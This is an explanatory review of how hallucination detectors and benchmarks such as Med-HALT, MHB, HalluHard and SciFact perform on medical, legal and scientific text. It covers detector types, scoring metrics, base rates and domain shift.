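# Hallucination Detection in Medical, Legal and Scientific Text: How Well AI Judges Keep Their Accuracy Outside General Text

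## What hallucination detectors do and what changes from one field to another

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or not supported by the source it should be based on. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write equally fluently whether they are right or wrong, so an invented court case looks much like a real one. A hallucination detector labels text as hallucinated or not. Some detectors are small classifiers, and others are language models prompted or trained for the task, which researchers call judges. Developers built most detectors on general text such as news summaries, short biographies and trivia answers. The most serious errors occur in medicine, law and science, where often only an expert can tell a wrong dose or a misstated court ruling from a correct one.

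Researchers disagree on how to define hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the word for confident errors and exclude answers such as "I am not sure, but maybe ...", because a hedge warns the reader. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, count only output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. If the training data end in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, a model that names Tokyo is wrong but has not hallucinated by their definition. A broader definition that includes outdated answers is more practical for detection, because a detector ought to flag a superseded dosing rule for a clinician even if the rule matches the training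 data.

A statement can contradict its source, or it can add something that the source neither supports nor refutes. Much of the literature calls contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and unsupported additions extrinsic hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine contradicts the article, while a summary that mentions a Chinese test of a COVID-19 vaccine makes an unsupported addition. Such an addition may well be true. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) describe an answer that names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds a completion date for the manuscript that is not in the reference text. In a discharge summary, listing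 an allergy that nobody recorded is an error of this kind even if the patient has the allergy.

Detectors also differ in whether they are given a source document. In source-given checking, the detector decides whether a supplied document supports a statement. *ThinknCheck* (2026), for example, gives a model a document, a claim and an instruction to use only the facts in the document, and requires a one-word answer, yes or no. In closed-book checking, the detector has no document and must decide whether the statement is true. The two methods can give opposite verdicts on the same sentence. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars; the answer "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the document.

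In practice, source-given detectors can also draw on knowledge from outside the source. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares several of them on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and finds that scorers built on language models sometimes match or beat its own method there. The suggested reason is that these scorers use biomedical knowledge from pre-training to judge what is plausible. This helps when the plausible statement is also the one the document supports, but hurts when the document departs from textbook knowledge, as a patient's record often does.

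### Kinds of detector

An entailment classifier reads a document and a statement and estimates whether the document implies the statement. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, place SummaC and AlignScore in this family. Both score a text by its agreement with the source. Entailment classifiers are usually small and need little compute. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested one of them, MiniCheck, on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies. MiniCheck reached a macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that weighs both labels equally) of 0.827, against 0.840 for the far larger GPT-4o. Biographies are general text, so this result is weak evidence of how the two would compare on case law or oncology notes. Training datasets from specialist fields exist but are small. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) had 693 labelled pairs from SciFact,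 a set of biomedical claims with abstracts, against 30,000 items from the general benchmark HaluEval.

A prompted judge is a general language model with instructions to find errors. It needs no further training, and rewriting the prompt can be enough to move it to another field. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark of questions, reference documents and answers from three models, with labels from human annotators. On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a hand-written prompt had an F1 score of 0.694 (F1 balances missed errors against false alarms), and a small Mistral model fine-tuned on labelled examples had 0.663. On RAGTruth, an older benchmark of the same type, the fine-tuned model did better, with 0.671 to the judge's 0.617. Judicial opinions and scientific papers are usually much longer than 5,000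 characters, and both approaches did worse on contexts above that length. The prompted judge fell to 0.621 and the fine-tuned model to 0.504.

Other judges first split a text into claims. "The agency approved the drug in 2019 for adults with severe asthma" becomes one claim about the date, one about the age group and one about the disease. FActScore, an early and influential example, checks each claim against a knowledge source and reports the fraction that the source supports. VeriScore, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, extracts only verifiable claims and leaves out opinions. Splitting shows the reader which part of an answer is wrong, which a single verdict on the whole answer cannot do. But Belikova and Rykov point out that the way a text is split affects the measurement, because it determines which units the system checks and how many there are. Careless splitting can also drop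 a qualifier such as "in patients with normal kidney function" and turn a correct sentence into a false claim. Detection is still difficult after splitting. On TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries, the best method in *Decomposed Entailment* reached an F1 of only 0.362, and more than three in four of its flags were false.

Some methods examine the model that wrote the text and need no outside evidence. SelfCheckGPT asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of possible hallucination. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the sampled answers into clusters c with the same meaning and computing H = −Σ P(c) log P(c), which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings diverge. Probes skip the sampling and read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. In *Real-Time Detection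 of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as they appear. On Llama-3.3-70B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These methods measure the model's uncertainty, which is only a proxy for error. A model that has learned an outdated guideline will repeat it in every sample, so the samples will agree. Kim and colleagues tested for such persistent errors by rephrasing each question and varying the instructions and sampling settings. They isolated the errors that no variation corrected and that the model never hedged. Across the detection methods they examined, hedged answers received higher hallucination scores than confident errors. Signals from inside the model detected the persistent errors better than signals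 from its output, but they require access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems generally lack.

Search agents retrieve their own evidence. SAFE, for example, splits an answer into facts, searches the web for each one and judges the fact against the results. This is thorough but slow, and Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, counted about 107 searches per answer. Their own agent groups related claims, searches only where its confidence is low and keeps short notes on what it found, which reduces the count to about three. The gain from searching depends on the benchmark. On VeriFastScore, which supplied the agent's training data, Claude Opus 4.8 without search accepted 69% of the unsupported claims and the agent accepted 42%. On FaStFact-Bench, which the agent had not trained on, the figures were 42% and 36%. Much of the agent's advantage therefore disappeared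 on a different benchmark, even though both benchmarks use general text.

### How to score a detector

Treat "hallucinated" as the positive class. A true positive (TP) is a hallucinated statement that the detector flags, a false positive (FP) a correct statement that it flags, a false negative (FN) a hallucinated statement that it misses, and a true negative (TN) a correct statement that it passes. Then:

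- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- macro-F1 = (F1 for "hallucinated" + F1 for "correct") / 2

Zheng and colleagues also report a false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that a detector accepts. It equals 1 minus recall.

Many detectors produce a score and leave the cut-off to the user. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rates the ranking without fixing a cut-off. For a random hallucinated item h and a random correct item c,

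AUROC = P(score of h > score of c) + ½ P(score of h = score of c).

F1 needs a floor for comparison, and the natural one is a detector that flags everything. Let p be the base rate, the share of statements that are hallucinated. The indiscriminate detector catches every error, so its recall is 1, and a fraction p of its flags are right, so its precision is p. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p).

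Flagging every answer as a hallucination gives an F1 of 0.67 at a base rate of 50% and under 0.10 at 5%. Base rates vary widely in practice. *HalluScan* (2026) reports that compact models hallucinated on 2.5% of commonsense questions and on 93% of the adversarial questions in TruthfulQA, which it classes as science. Flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.05 on the commonsense set and 0.96 on TruthfulQA. Macro-F1 limits this effect, because a detector that never answers "correct" has an F1 of zero for that class. Its macro-F1 is therefore p / (1 + p), where p is the base rate, and is at most one half. The same arithmetic explains why a baseline in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* that labels every claim true gets a macro-F1 of only 0.364, although 57% of its answers are right.

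Published F1 scores look different when compared with the floor, the F1 a detector would get by flagging every answer. Chen and colleagues report an F1 of about 0.34 for SelfCheckGPT on RAGTruth, with recall 0.94 and precision 0.21. Together with the reported accuracy, those figures imply a base rate near 18% and hence a floor of about 0.31. SelfCheckGPT was flagging roughly four answers in five and beat the floor by only a few hundredths. Chen and colleagues chose its cut-off to maximise F1, which pushes a weak detector towards flagging most answers. The prompted judge scored 0.617 on the same data, about twice the floor. It scored 0.651 on Dolly, a small benchmark with a base rate of 44.5%, but that is a much weaker result because the floor there is 0.62.

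Scores also depend on the unit that annotators mark. Belikova and Rykov give an example of a single prediction that scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation marks characters, words, named entities or sentences. A score for whole answers in medicine is therefore not directly comparable to a score for phrases in law.

### Domain shift

Belikova and Rykov write a detector's benchmark score as an average over a joint distribution of inputs, outputs, evidence and labels. In a shorter notation, let x be a statement with whatever evidence comes with it, y the right label, d the detector and m the measure of agreement. Then

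score = E[ m(d(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P(x, y).

Domain shift is a difference between the distribution P(x, y) on which developers built a detector and the one on which someone uses it. If P(x, y) changes, the detector's score will change even if the detector stays the same. Since P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), the difference can enter in three places.

The distribution of texts, P(x), may change while the standard for an error stays the same. A clinical note may read "Pt c/o SOB, on MTX 15 mg PO qw", meaning the patient complains of shortness of breath and takes methotrexate by mouth once a week. A court order may read "Cert. granted, judgment vacated, case remanded." A biology abstract may report that "TP53 knockdown lowered p21 expression (n = 6, p = 0.03)." A summary that changed the weekly methotrexate to a daily dose would be wrong by anyone's standard, and dangerous,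 but a detector trained on news may not recognize that "qw" means "weekly".

The correct label for the same text, P(y | x), may change from one field to another. If a summary says "The patient has no drug allergies" and the note never mentions allergies, a casual reader may accept the statement, but a clinician would see an unsupported finding. "The court held that the search was unlawful" may look faithful to an opinion in which the judge said so in passing, but to a lawyer a passing remark is not a holding and is not binding. A newspaper might report that "Coffee lowers the risk of stroke" when a study found an association, which a reviewer would call an overstatement. More exposure to the field's vocabulary does not fix this problem, because a detector may process the terms correctly and still apply the wrong standard. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized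 hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) define a hallucination as an unhedged statement that a person qualified to assess it judges to be incoherent, incorrect or unverified. They argue that benchmark builders need such people when writing the questions, not only when reviewing the answers.

The base rate of hallucination, P(y), may change while hallucinated and correct statements each look the same as before. "The patient takes lisinopril 10 mg daily" is seldom wrong when a model copies it from a medication list and more often wrong when the model fills a gap in the record. Similarly, "The Ninth Circuit adopted this test in 2008" is less likely to be wrong if the model uses a legal database instead of memory, and "The trial enrolled 412 patients" is less likely to be wrong if the model has the abstract.

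Base rates do more damage than intuition suggests. Take a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and give it 1,000 statements. If 500 are wrong, it flags 450 of them along with 50 of the 500 correct ones, and its precision is 450/500, or 0.90. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 45 of them along with 95 of the 950 correct ones. Precision is now 45/140, about 0.32, and two flags in three are false alarms. F1 falls from 0.90 to about 0.47. The judge has not become any worse at telling right from wrong, and its AUROC would be the same in both cases. In general, with recall r and false-alarm rate f,

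precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The same formula applies to training data. Obeso and colleagues labelled their data with a language model that could search the web, then tested this labeller on Wikipedia passages with planted errors. It caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the untouched names, dates and other details. If those rates held on text where 5% of such details were wrong, only about one "hallucinated" label in five would be correct. Obeso and colleagues used prompts designed to draw out many errors, which reduces the share of these labels that are wrong. A hospital collecting its own training data from routine notes would not have that advantage.

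Each kind of shift needs a different fix. If only the base rate has changed, the detector's ranking still holds and a new cut-off may be enough. Unfamiliar wording requires a detector trained on more of the field's text. A different standard for what counts as an error requires new instructions or new labels. Expert labels are expensive, and Belikova and Rykov observe that more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on the data it was trained on but less portable to other data. A move from news to medicine usually involves all three shifts at once, and a single drop in F1 does not show which of them caused it.

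### What depends on the verdicts

Developers use judges' verdicts both to score models and to train them, so an error that the judge cannot detect doesn't lower a model's benchmark score, and training doesn't discourage it. Scoring a judge against labels from another language model can hide this problem. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues tested a judge with a few examples in its prompt and measured an F1 of 0.93 against labels from a language model, but only 0.69 against human labels.

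## Med-HALT and other tests of how often models hallucinate

Some hallucination benchmarks ask a language model questions and count the false or unsupported statements in its answers. Others test whether the model can detect errors in someone else's text. Researchers give it a text whose errors they already know, then count how many it catches and how many correct statements it wrongly flags. Med-HALT, one of the first hallucination benchmarks for medicine, mostly tests the model's own answers, as do several newer benchmarks in medicine and law. Their results help estimate how many errors there are to detect, but a model that rarely makes false statements may still miss them in another author's text.

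### The seven tests in Med-HALT

*Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) has three reasoning tests based on multiple-choice questions from Indian, Spanish, Taiwanese and US medical exams. Its four memory tests are based on PubMed, a public index of biomedical articles in which each article has an identifier and a web address.

| Test | What the model receives | Correct response | Items |
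|---|---|---|---|
| False confidence | A question, its options and a randomly suggested answer | A verdict on the suggested answer, with reasons | 18,866 |
| None of the above | A question with "None of the above" in place of the correct option | "None of the above" | 18,866 |
| Fake question | A nonsensical medical question with options | "I do not know" | 1,858 |
| Abstract to link | An article's abstract | Its PubMed address | 4,916 |
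| Title to link | An article's title | Its PubMed address | 4,916 |
| Identifier to title | A PubMed identifier | The article's title | 4,916 |
| Link to title | A PubMed address | The article's title | 4,916 |

In the false-confidence test, the model plays a teacher who reviews a student's answer. The prompt includes a warning that the answer may be wrong. The model has to label the answer as right or wrong, name the correct option and explain why the other options are wrong.

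Human experts wrote some of the fake questions and GPT-3.5 generated the rest. One fake question was which biopsy finding would confirm Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet) in a mermaid. GPT-3.5's output was the finding that would be correct in a human, with the explanation that the diagnosis works similarly in mermaids. The memory tests also include fake items, such as a malformed identifier and an abstract about a magical flower in the land of the undead. The correct response to these is that the article does not exist.

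One item from the none-of-the-above test asks who coined the phrase "clean tooth never decays". The options are Perrie Fauchard (a misspelling of Pierre Fauchard, an eighteenth-century French dentist), Dean, MJ Rihanna and "None of the above". GPT-3.5 chose Fauchard and supported the choice with details of his 1728 book on dentistry. Falcon 40B, an open model, correctly chose "None of the above" but then said that Dean had coined the phrase. Its choice still counts as correct. Text-Davinci, an older OpenAI model, also chose correctly but credited the phrase to a 1921 article by William Gies. The scoring does not check whether that article exists.

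Pal and colleagues award 1 point for a correct answer and deduct 0.25 for a wrong one, as many medical examinations do. For a model with accuracy a, the mean score is therefore

S = a − 0.25(1 − a) = 1.25a − 0.25.

The score is zero at 20% accuracy, which is what random guessing among five options would give. The formula has no separate outcome for abstaining. When Falcon 40B was given the title of a real article on telemedicine and answered "Unknown", the answer counted as wrong, just as an invented address would. Kim, Gal and colleagues propose a definition that exempts hedged answers, and under it Falcon's answer would not be a hallucination.

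The published scores are harder to interpret than the accuracies and hard to compare across tests. They match total points divided by 100, not the mean in the formula, so a test with more items can produce a larger score. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, has a published score of 188.66 on the none-of-the-above test. That is the score for a perfect run, but the model's accuracy of 77.53% corresponds to about 135.7.

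| Model (2023 results) | False confidence | None of the above | Fake question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 42.2% | 77.5% | 97.3% |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 13.3% | 15.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2% | 27.6% | 71.6% |
| Text-Davinci | 16.8% | 63.9% | 82.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 18.7% | 58.7% | 99.9% |

These models are long obsolete, but their results are still informative. Falcon 40B recognized almost every fake question but failed more than four in five false-confidence items. The chat version of Llama-2 70B, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, did far worse than the original. Formatting explains part of that drop, because 41% of the chat version's false-confidence outputs were malformed and Pal and colleagues counted them as failures. None of its outputs on the fake questions were malformed, so formatting cannot explain the drop there.

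No model scored above 40.46% on the four memory tests, and Falcon 40B got exactly that score on three of them. The most likely explanation is that about 40% of the items in those three tests are fake and Falcon answered "Unknown" every time, which would mean that the top-scoring model recalled no articles.

### Newer models on medical tests

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, ran Med-HALT on later models. They compared general models, including o1-preview, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0, with three models that had extra training on medical text. Each model answered the questions unaided and then with four kinds of help: a system prompt that discouraged fabrication, an instruction to think step by step, passages from a medical retrieval system, and Google search results. Gemini 2.0 Thinking with search hallucinated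 least. Thinking step by step helped most consistently across models, while search added little for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

Two of the medical models, PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, hallucinated at rates around 60%, well above those of the best general models. Kim, Jeong and colleagues conclude that broad reasoning ability matters more than training on medical data. The comparison is weak evidence for that because the medical models, which derive from the early open model LLaMA, differ from the general models in age and size as well as in training. A fairer test would compare each medical model with the same model before its medical training.

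The study also used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to score each answer by its similarity to the correct option and to the question. Similarity is a poor measure of truth in medicine, because "start the drug" and "do not start the drug" share most of their words and tend to have similar embeddings. Restating the question can also raise an answer's score.

In medical imaging, *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports a similar gap. The median hallucination-free rate was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones. The medical models scored slightly higher on overall performance, at 88.7% to 85.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A hospital could not have predicted the hallucination rates from the overall performance scores. The suggested cause is that narrow clinical training gives a model strong priors, which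 shape its output when a case is ambiguous.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues also had seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise mark hallucinations in longer answers. Five models put the events in 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in order, interpreted the laboratory results and proposed diagnoses. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 24.6% on the ordering task, while o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no hallucinations on diagnosis. The journal published these cases between 2000 and 2018, so the diagnoses may have been in the models' training data. The annotators also marked some omissions as hallucinations, such as a patient's earlier gastric bypass missing from a timeline. Omissions can be dangerous, but a detector that checks each statement in the text would miss them.

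### From answering well to finding errors

A model can get a high Med-HALT score without being able to detect errors. The correct response to every item in the none-of-the-above test is "None of the above", so a program that always printed that would get 100%. Every question in the fake-question test is fake, so a program that always printed "I do not know" would also get 100%. Neither test includes ordinary questions on which such a program would fail, so neither measures false alarms. The base rate is 1, so the F1 floor is also 1.

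The fake questions are also much easier to spot than most errors in clinical text, because a reader needs no medical knowledge to know that mermaids do not exist. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle invented and obscure subjects with 350 short questions. In art and research, where the invented and obscure subjects shared the same question templates, models abstained more often when the artwork or paper was invented and were more likely to guess when it was real but little known. A misstated result from a minor trial is more like the obscure case than the invented one.

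The memory tests have even less to do with detecting hallucinations. A model can recall a paper's identifier and still fail to detect that a summary reverses the paper's finding. A judge with access to PubMed doesn't need to recall the identifier, because it can look it up.

The false-confidence test is the closest to hallucination detection, because the model has to assess an answer it did not write. It is still easier than most detection work, because any error is a whole wrong option and the correct option is on the list the model is given. If a discharge summary gets the diagnosis, the drug and the dose right but says "daily" where the chart says "weekly", the judge has no list of alternatives and no indication of which word is wrong.

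The published results for this test do not separate missed errors from false alarms either. Several small models had accuracies below 2%, which is odd for a yes-or-no verdict. If the suggested answer were picked at random from four options, a model that accepted every answer would be right about a quarter of the time, and one that rejected every answer about three quarters. Either nearly all the suggestions were wrong and these models accepted them, which would be a serious failure to detect errors, or the scoring required more than the verdict, in which case the low accuracies might only mean that the models could not name the correct option.

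A model that is good at answering questions can still be a weak judge. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and grades a student by comparing the student's answers with its own. It rejects a correct answer whenever it is wrong itself, so its false-alarm rate is 0.20. It accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. If its mistakes are independent of the student's and spread evenly over the three wrong options, that happens with probability 0.20/3, or about 0.07, so its recall is about 0.93. If 5% of the student's answers are wrong, its precision is about 0.20, meaning that about four out of five flags are false alarms.

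The assumption that the two models make independent mistakes is also optimistic. Two models that learned from the same outdated textbook would tend to make the same mistakes, so a judge would accept the errors it shares with the model it is checking. To measure how often judges miss errors, a benchmark has to give them finished answers, some correct and some incorrect. *MedHallu* (2025) does this with 10,000 medical question-answer pairs.

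### MHB: errors in the conversation and in the question

*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a medical benchmark with two tasks, one of which comes close to testing detection. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated traps for both tasks from a list of 14 types, including non-existent drugs, fabricated guidelines, unsafe advice and outdated treatments. It also generated rubrics, short criteria that a good response must meet. The benchmark has 4,695 samples and 20,288 rubrics.

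The dialogue task takes realistic medical conversations and inserts an error into the earlier turns. In one example, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating. In the original conversation, the assistant tells the user to call emergency services, but in the altered version it attributes the symptoms to stress or fatigue and suggests resting at home. The user then asks how best to rest, and the tested model writes the next reply. To do well, the model must recognize that the earlier advice was dangerous and correct it.

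The report task leaves a published case report unchanged and adds a question that the report cannot answer. One example asks for a tumour's "CRHI" and how that index should guide treatment, but no such index exists. The model should refuse to treat the index as real. Because the error is in the question and not in the report, the task tests whether the model writing the answer accepts a false premise.

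Sixty licensed physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the samples. For each sample, one physician checked that the trap was plausible, verifiably false and consistent with its context, and that the rubrics matched the trap. A second physician verified this work, and two more joined if the first two disagreed. In the chest-pain example, an automatically generated rubric required the model to advise medical attention if symptoms persisted, so a reply that told the user to wait and see could have passed. The corrected rubric requires the model to urge emergency care for a possible heart attack.

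The hallucination rate in MHB is the share of rubrics that a model's responses fail. Across both tasks, it ranged from 29.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 59.0% for Qwen3-235B.

| Model | Dialogue task | Report task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 62.4% |

Claude had less than half Gemini's failure rate on the dialogues but did slightly worse than Gemini on the reports. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4.1 on the dialogues and much better on the reports. Correcting an error in a conversation and resisting a false premise in a question therefore seem to be at least partly separate skills. Averaging the two tasks hides this difference.

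The dialogue task only partly tests detection. It requires a reply rather than a judgment of whether the earlier turn was accurate, so a model could recommend emergency care for chest pain by default, without detecting that the earlier turn had said otherwise. Every conversation contains a trap, so a model that treated every statement as suspect would not lose points for false alarms. The rubrics also cover more than hallucination. One for the "CRHI" question requires a discussion of the patient's kidney function, so a response that omitted it would count towards the hallucination rate even if it contained no false statement.

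DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each response met its rubrics and was also one of the models tested. The physicians validated the traps and the rubrics, but Lu and colleagues do not report comparing DeepSeek-R1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts. A model may score answers that resemble its own too highly, so DeepSeek-R1's position in the ranking is less certain than those of the other models.

### HalluHard: law, research, medicine and coding

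Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) profiled the legal hallucinations of language models in *Large Legal Fictions* and released their data for use as a benchmark. Some of the same researchers later studied commercial legal research tools. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, takes 200 of its 250 legal questions from that later study. It also has 250 questions on research papers, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming.

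HalluHard also tests models that write answers, but in longer exchanges than Med-HALT. After the model answers the first question, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every prompt requires inline citations. In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three turns, partly because the models repeated their own errors. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answers reappeared later, depending on the model. The models could see their earlier answers but did not correct these errors, though nobody had asked them to check.

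The judge that scores the answers is a search agent. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts individual claims, each with its citation.
2. It searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It fetches full pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated.

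Under the strict instructions for legal claims, a citation with the wrong year counts as a hallucination even if the statement of law is true. So does a description that the source only partly supports. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so a separate judge checks each whole response for packages, imports and functions that don't exist.

The models under test all date from the second half of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were the strongest.

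| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

The coding figures are shares of whole responses and the others are shares of claims, so comparing them means little. The figures also don't establish that medicine is harder than law, because the legal questions include bar exam problems, whose rules appear in many textbooks and court opinions, while the medical questions come from particular guidelines. With search, Opus 4.5 had nearly the same hallucination rate in all three fields. Search removed about a third of GPT-5.2's hallucinations in research and medicine but did not help it in law.

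On research questions, search also reduced Opus 4.5's faulty references by a larger proportion than its unsupported claims. The share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, while the share that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with thinking, the share of unsupported claims was still 51.6% with search. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper exists, but it specifies that the answers should not change over time. A detector that checked only whether the cited paper exists would pass this claim.

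HalluHard's hallucination rates depend on the accuracy of its judge, which is itself a detector. To check the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of decisions about references and 87.9% of decisions about content, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% respectively. SAFE, an older search agent that reads only snippets of web pages, agreed with the consensus on 81.8% of content decisions, so reading full sources, as HalluHard's judge does, seems to help. The sample is small, and agreement on research papers may not carry over to court opinions or clinical guidelines.

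A judge's errors distort the hallucination rates that it measures. If p is the true share of unsupported claims, r the judge's recall and f its false-alarm rate, the measured rate is

q = rp + f(1 − p), and so p = (q − f) / (r − f).

If the judge had a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, Opus 4.5's measured rate of 84.0% on research questions would correspond to a true rate of 92.5%, and its measured rate of 29.6% with search to a true rate of 24.5%. Search would then have helped more than the published figures show. This correction requires both recall and the false-alarm rate, so an overall agreement rate is not enough. Where 84% of claims are unsupported, a judge that rejected every claim would agree with the correct labels 84% of the time, only four points below the agreement that Fan and colleagues measured on content.

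## The view that detectors fail outside the field they were built for

HalluHard's rates for law and medicine rest on the assumption that a judge checked on research papers is about as accurate in other fields. Several research groups have tested that assumption on detectors that learn from labelled examples, and most found that it fails. A detector learns whatever separates wrong answers from right ones in its training data. Some of these cues are general, such as a mismatch between a number in the source and a number in the summary. Many may be specific to that data, such as the topics, the style in which one model makes mistakes, or the phrasing of a wrong guess about a film star. These specific cues are missing or misleading in a cardiology report. If so, a hospital or law firm could learn almost nothing from a published score on general text, and would have to build a detector from labelled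 errors in its own documents.

### From HaluEval to SciFact

Chundru and Biswas report the most severe failure in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They trained a classifier, DeBERTa-v3, on the general benchmark HaluEval and then ran it unchanged on SciFact's biomedical claims. DeBERTa-v3 is a small language model that does not generate text. Given a prompt, a source text and a response, the trained classifier returns the probability that the response is hallucinated.

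HaluEval's 30,000 items are split equally among question answering, dialogue and summarization. Half of the responses in each task are faithful, and ChatGPT wrote the other half under prompts designed to produce hallucinations. Chundru and Biswas used 21,000 items for training, 4,500 for testing and the rest for tuning.

SciFact, a 2020 dataset, pairs scientific claims with evidence from 5,183 abstracts. Chundru and Biswas took 693 pairs in which the evidence either supports or contradicts the claim, and counted the contradicted claims as hallucinated. For example, a claim that a drug lowers blood pressure would count as hallucinated if the abstract reported no effect. Their test set had 106 pairs. They also tried three ways of adapting a classifier to SciFact, each with the same 484 training pairs.

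| Classifier | Training on labelled errors | Test set | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | HaluEval | HaluEval | 0.913 | 0.915 | 0.977 |
| DeBERTa | HaluEval | SciFact | 0.349 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa | SciFact | SciFact | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa | HaluEval, then SciFact | SciFact | 0.472 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT | SciFact | SciFact | 0.764 | 0.627 | 0.808 |

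An F1 of 0.517 may look like half of a good score, but it is what a detector would get by flagging every claim. An accuracy of 0.349 on 106 claims means 37 right verdicts and 69 wrong ones. F1 can also be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where FP + FN is the number of wrong verdicts, so

0.517 = 2TP / (2TP + 69), which gives TP = 37.

All 37 correct verdicts were therefore flags on contradicted claims, and the classifier passed none of the supported claims. If it also missed no contradicted claims, they made up 37 of the 106 claims, a base rate of 0.349, and flagging every claim would give an F1 of 2 × 0.349 / 1.349 = 0.517.

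The AUROC of 0.515 means that the classifier ranked contradicted claims hardly any higher than supported ones. Raising the cut-off would therefore not fix it, as it would if the classifier had merely flagged too many claims. Nor can the low AUROC be explained by a change in the base rate alone, which is the mildest kind of domain shift. The base rate is 50% in HaluEval and about 35% in SciFact, but that difference by itself would have left the AUROC near 0.977.

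Only one of the three adaptations worked, the one with PubMedBERT. PubMedBERT is a small model like DeBERTa, but its developers pre-trained it on biomedical abstracts and papers. Both adapted versions of DeBERTa were less accurate than a detector that called every claim supported, which would have an accuracy of 0.651 on this test set. Chundru and Biswas conclude that the text used to pre-train a model matters more than the labelled examples used to train it afterwards.

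Chundru and Biswas's own results on HaluEval suggest a simpler explanation for DeBERTa's poor performance, which is that it had too little training data. When they retrained it on 2,100 HaluEval items, its F1 on HaluEval was 0.01, and it needed about 5,300 items to reach 0.70. It would probably have failed with 484 examples from any field, including general text. PubMedBERT succeeded with the same 484, which suggests that familiarity with biomedical writing helps. Chundru and Biswas did not test whether PubMedBERT would work on SciFact after training on HaluEval. If it did, a hospital would need a different starting model but could avoid the expense of labelling medical errors.

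The test set is also small. With 37 contradicted and 69 supported claims, the usual approximation for the standard error of an AUROC gives these 95% intervals:

- DeBERTa trained on HaluEval: 0.40 to 0.63
- DeBERTa trained on SciFact: 0.47 to 0.70
- DeBERTa trained on both: 0.50 to 0.72
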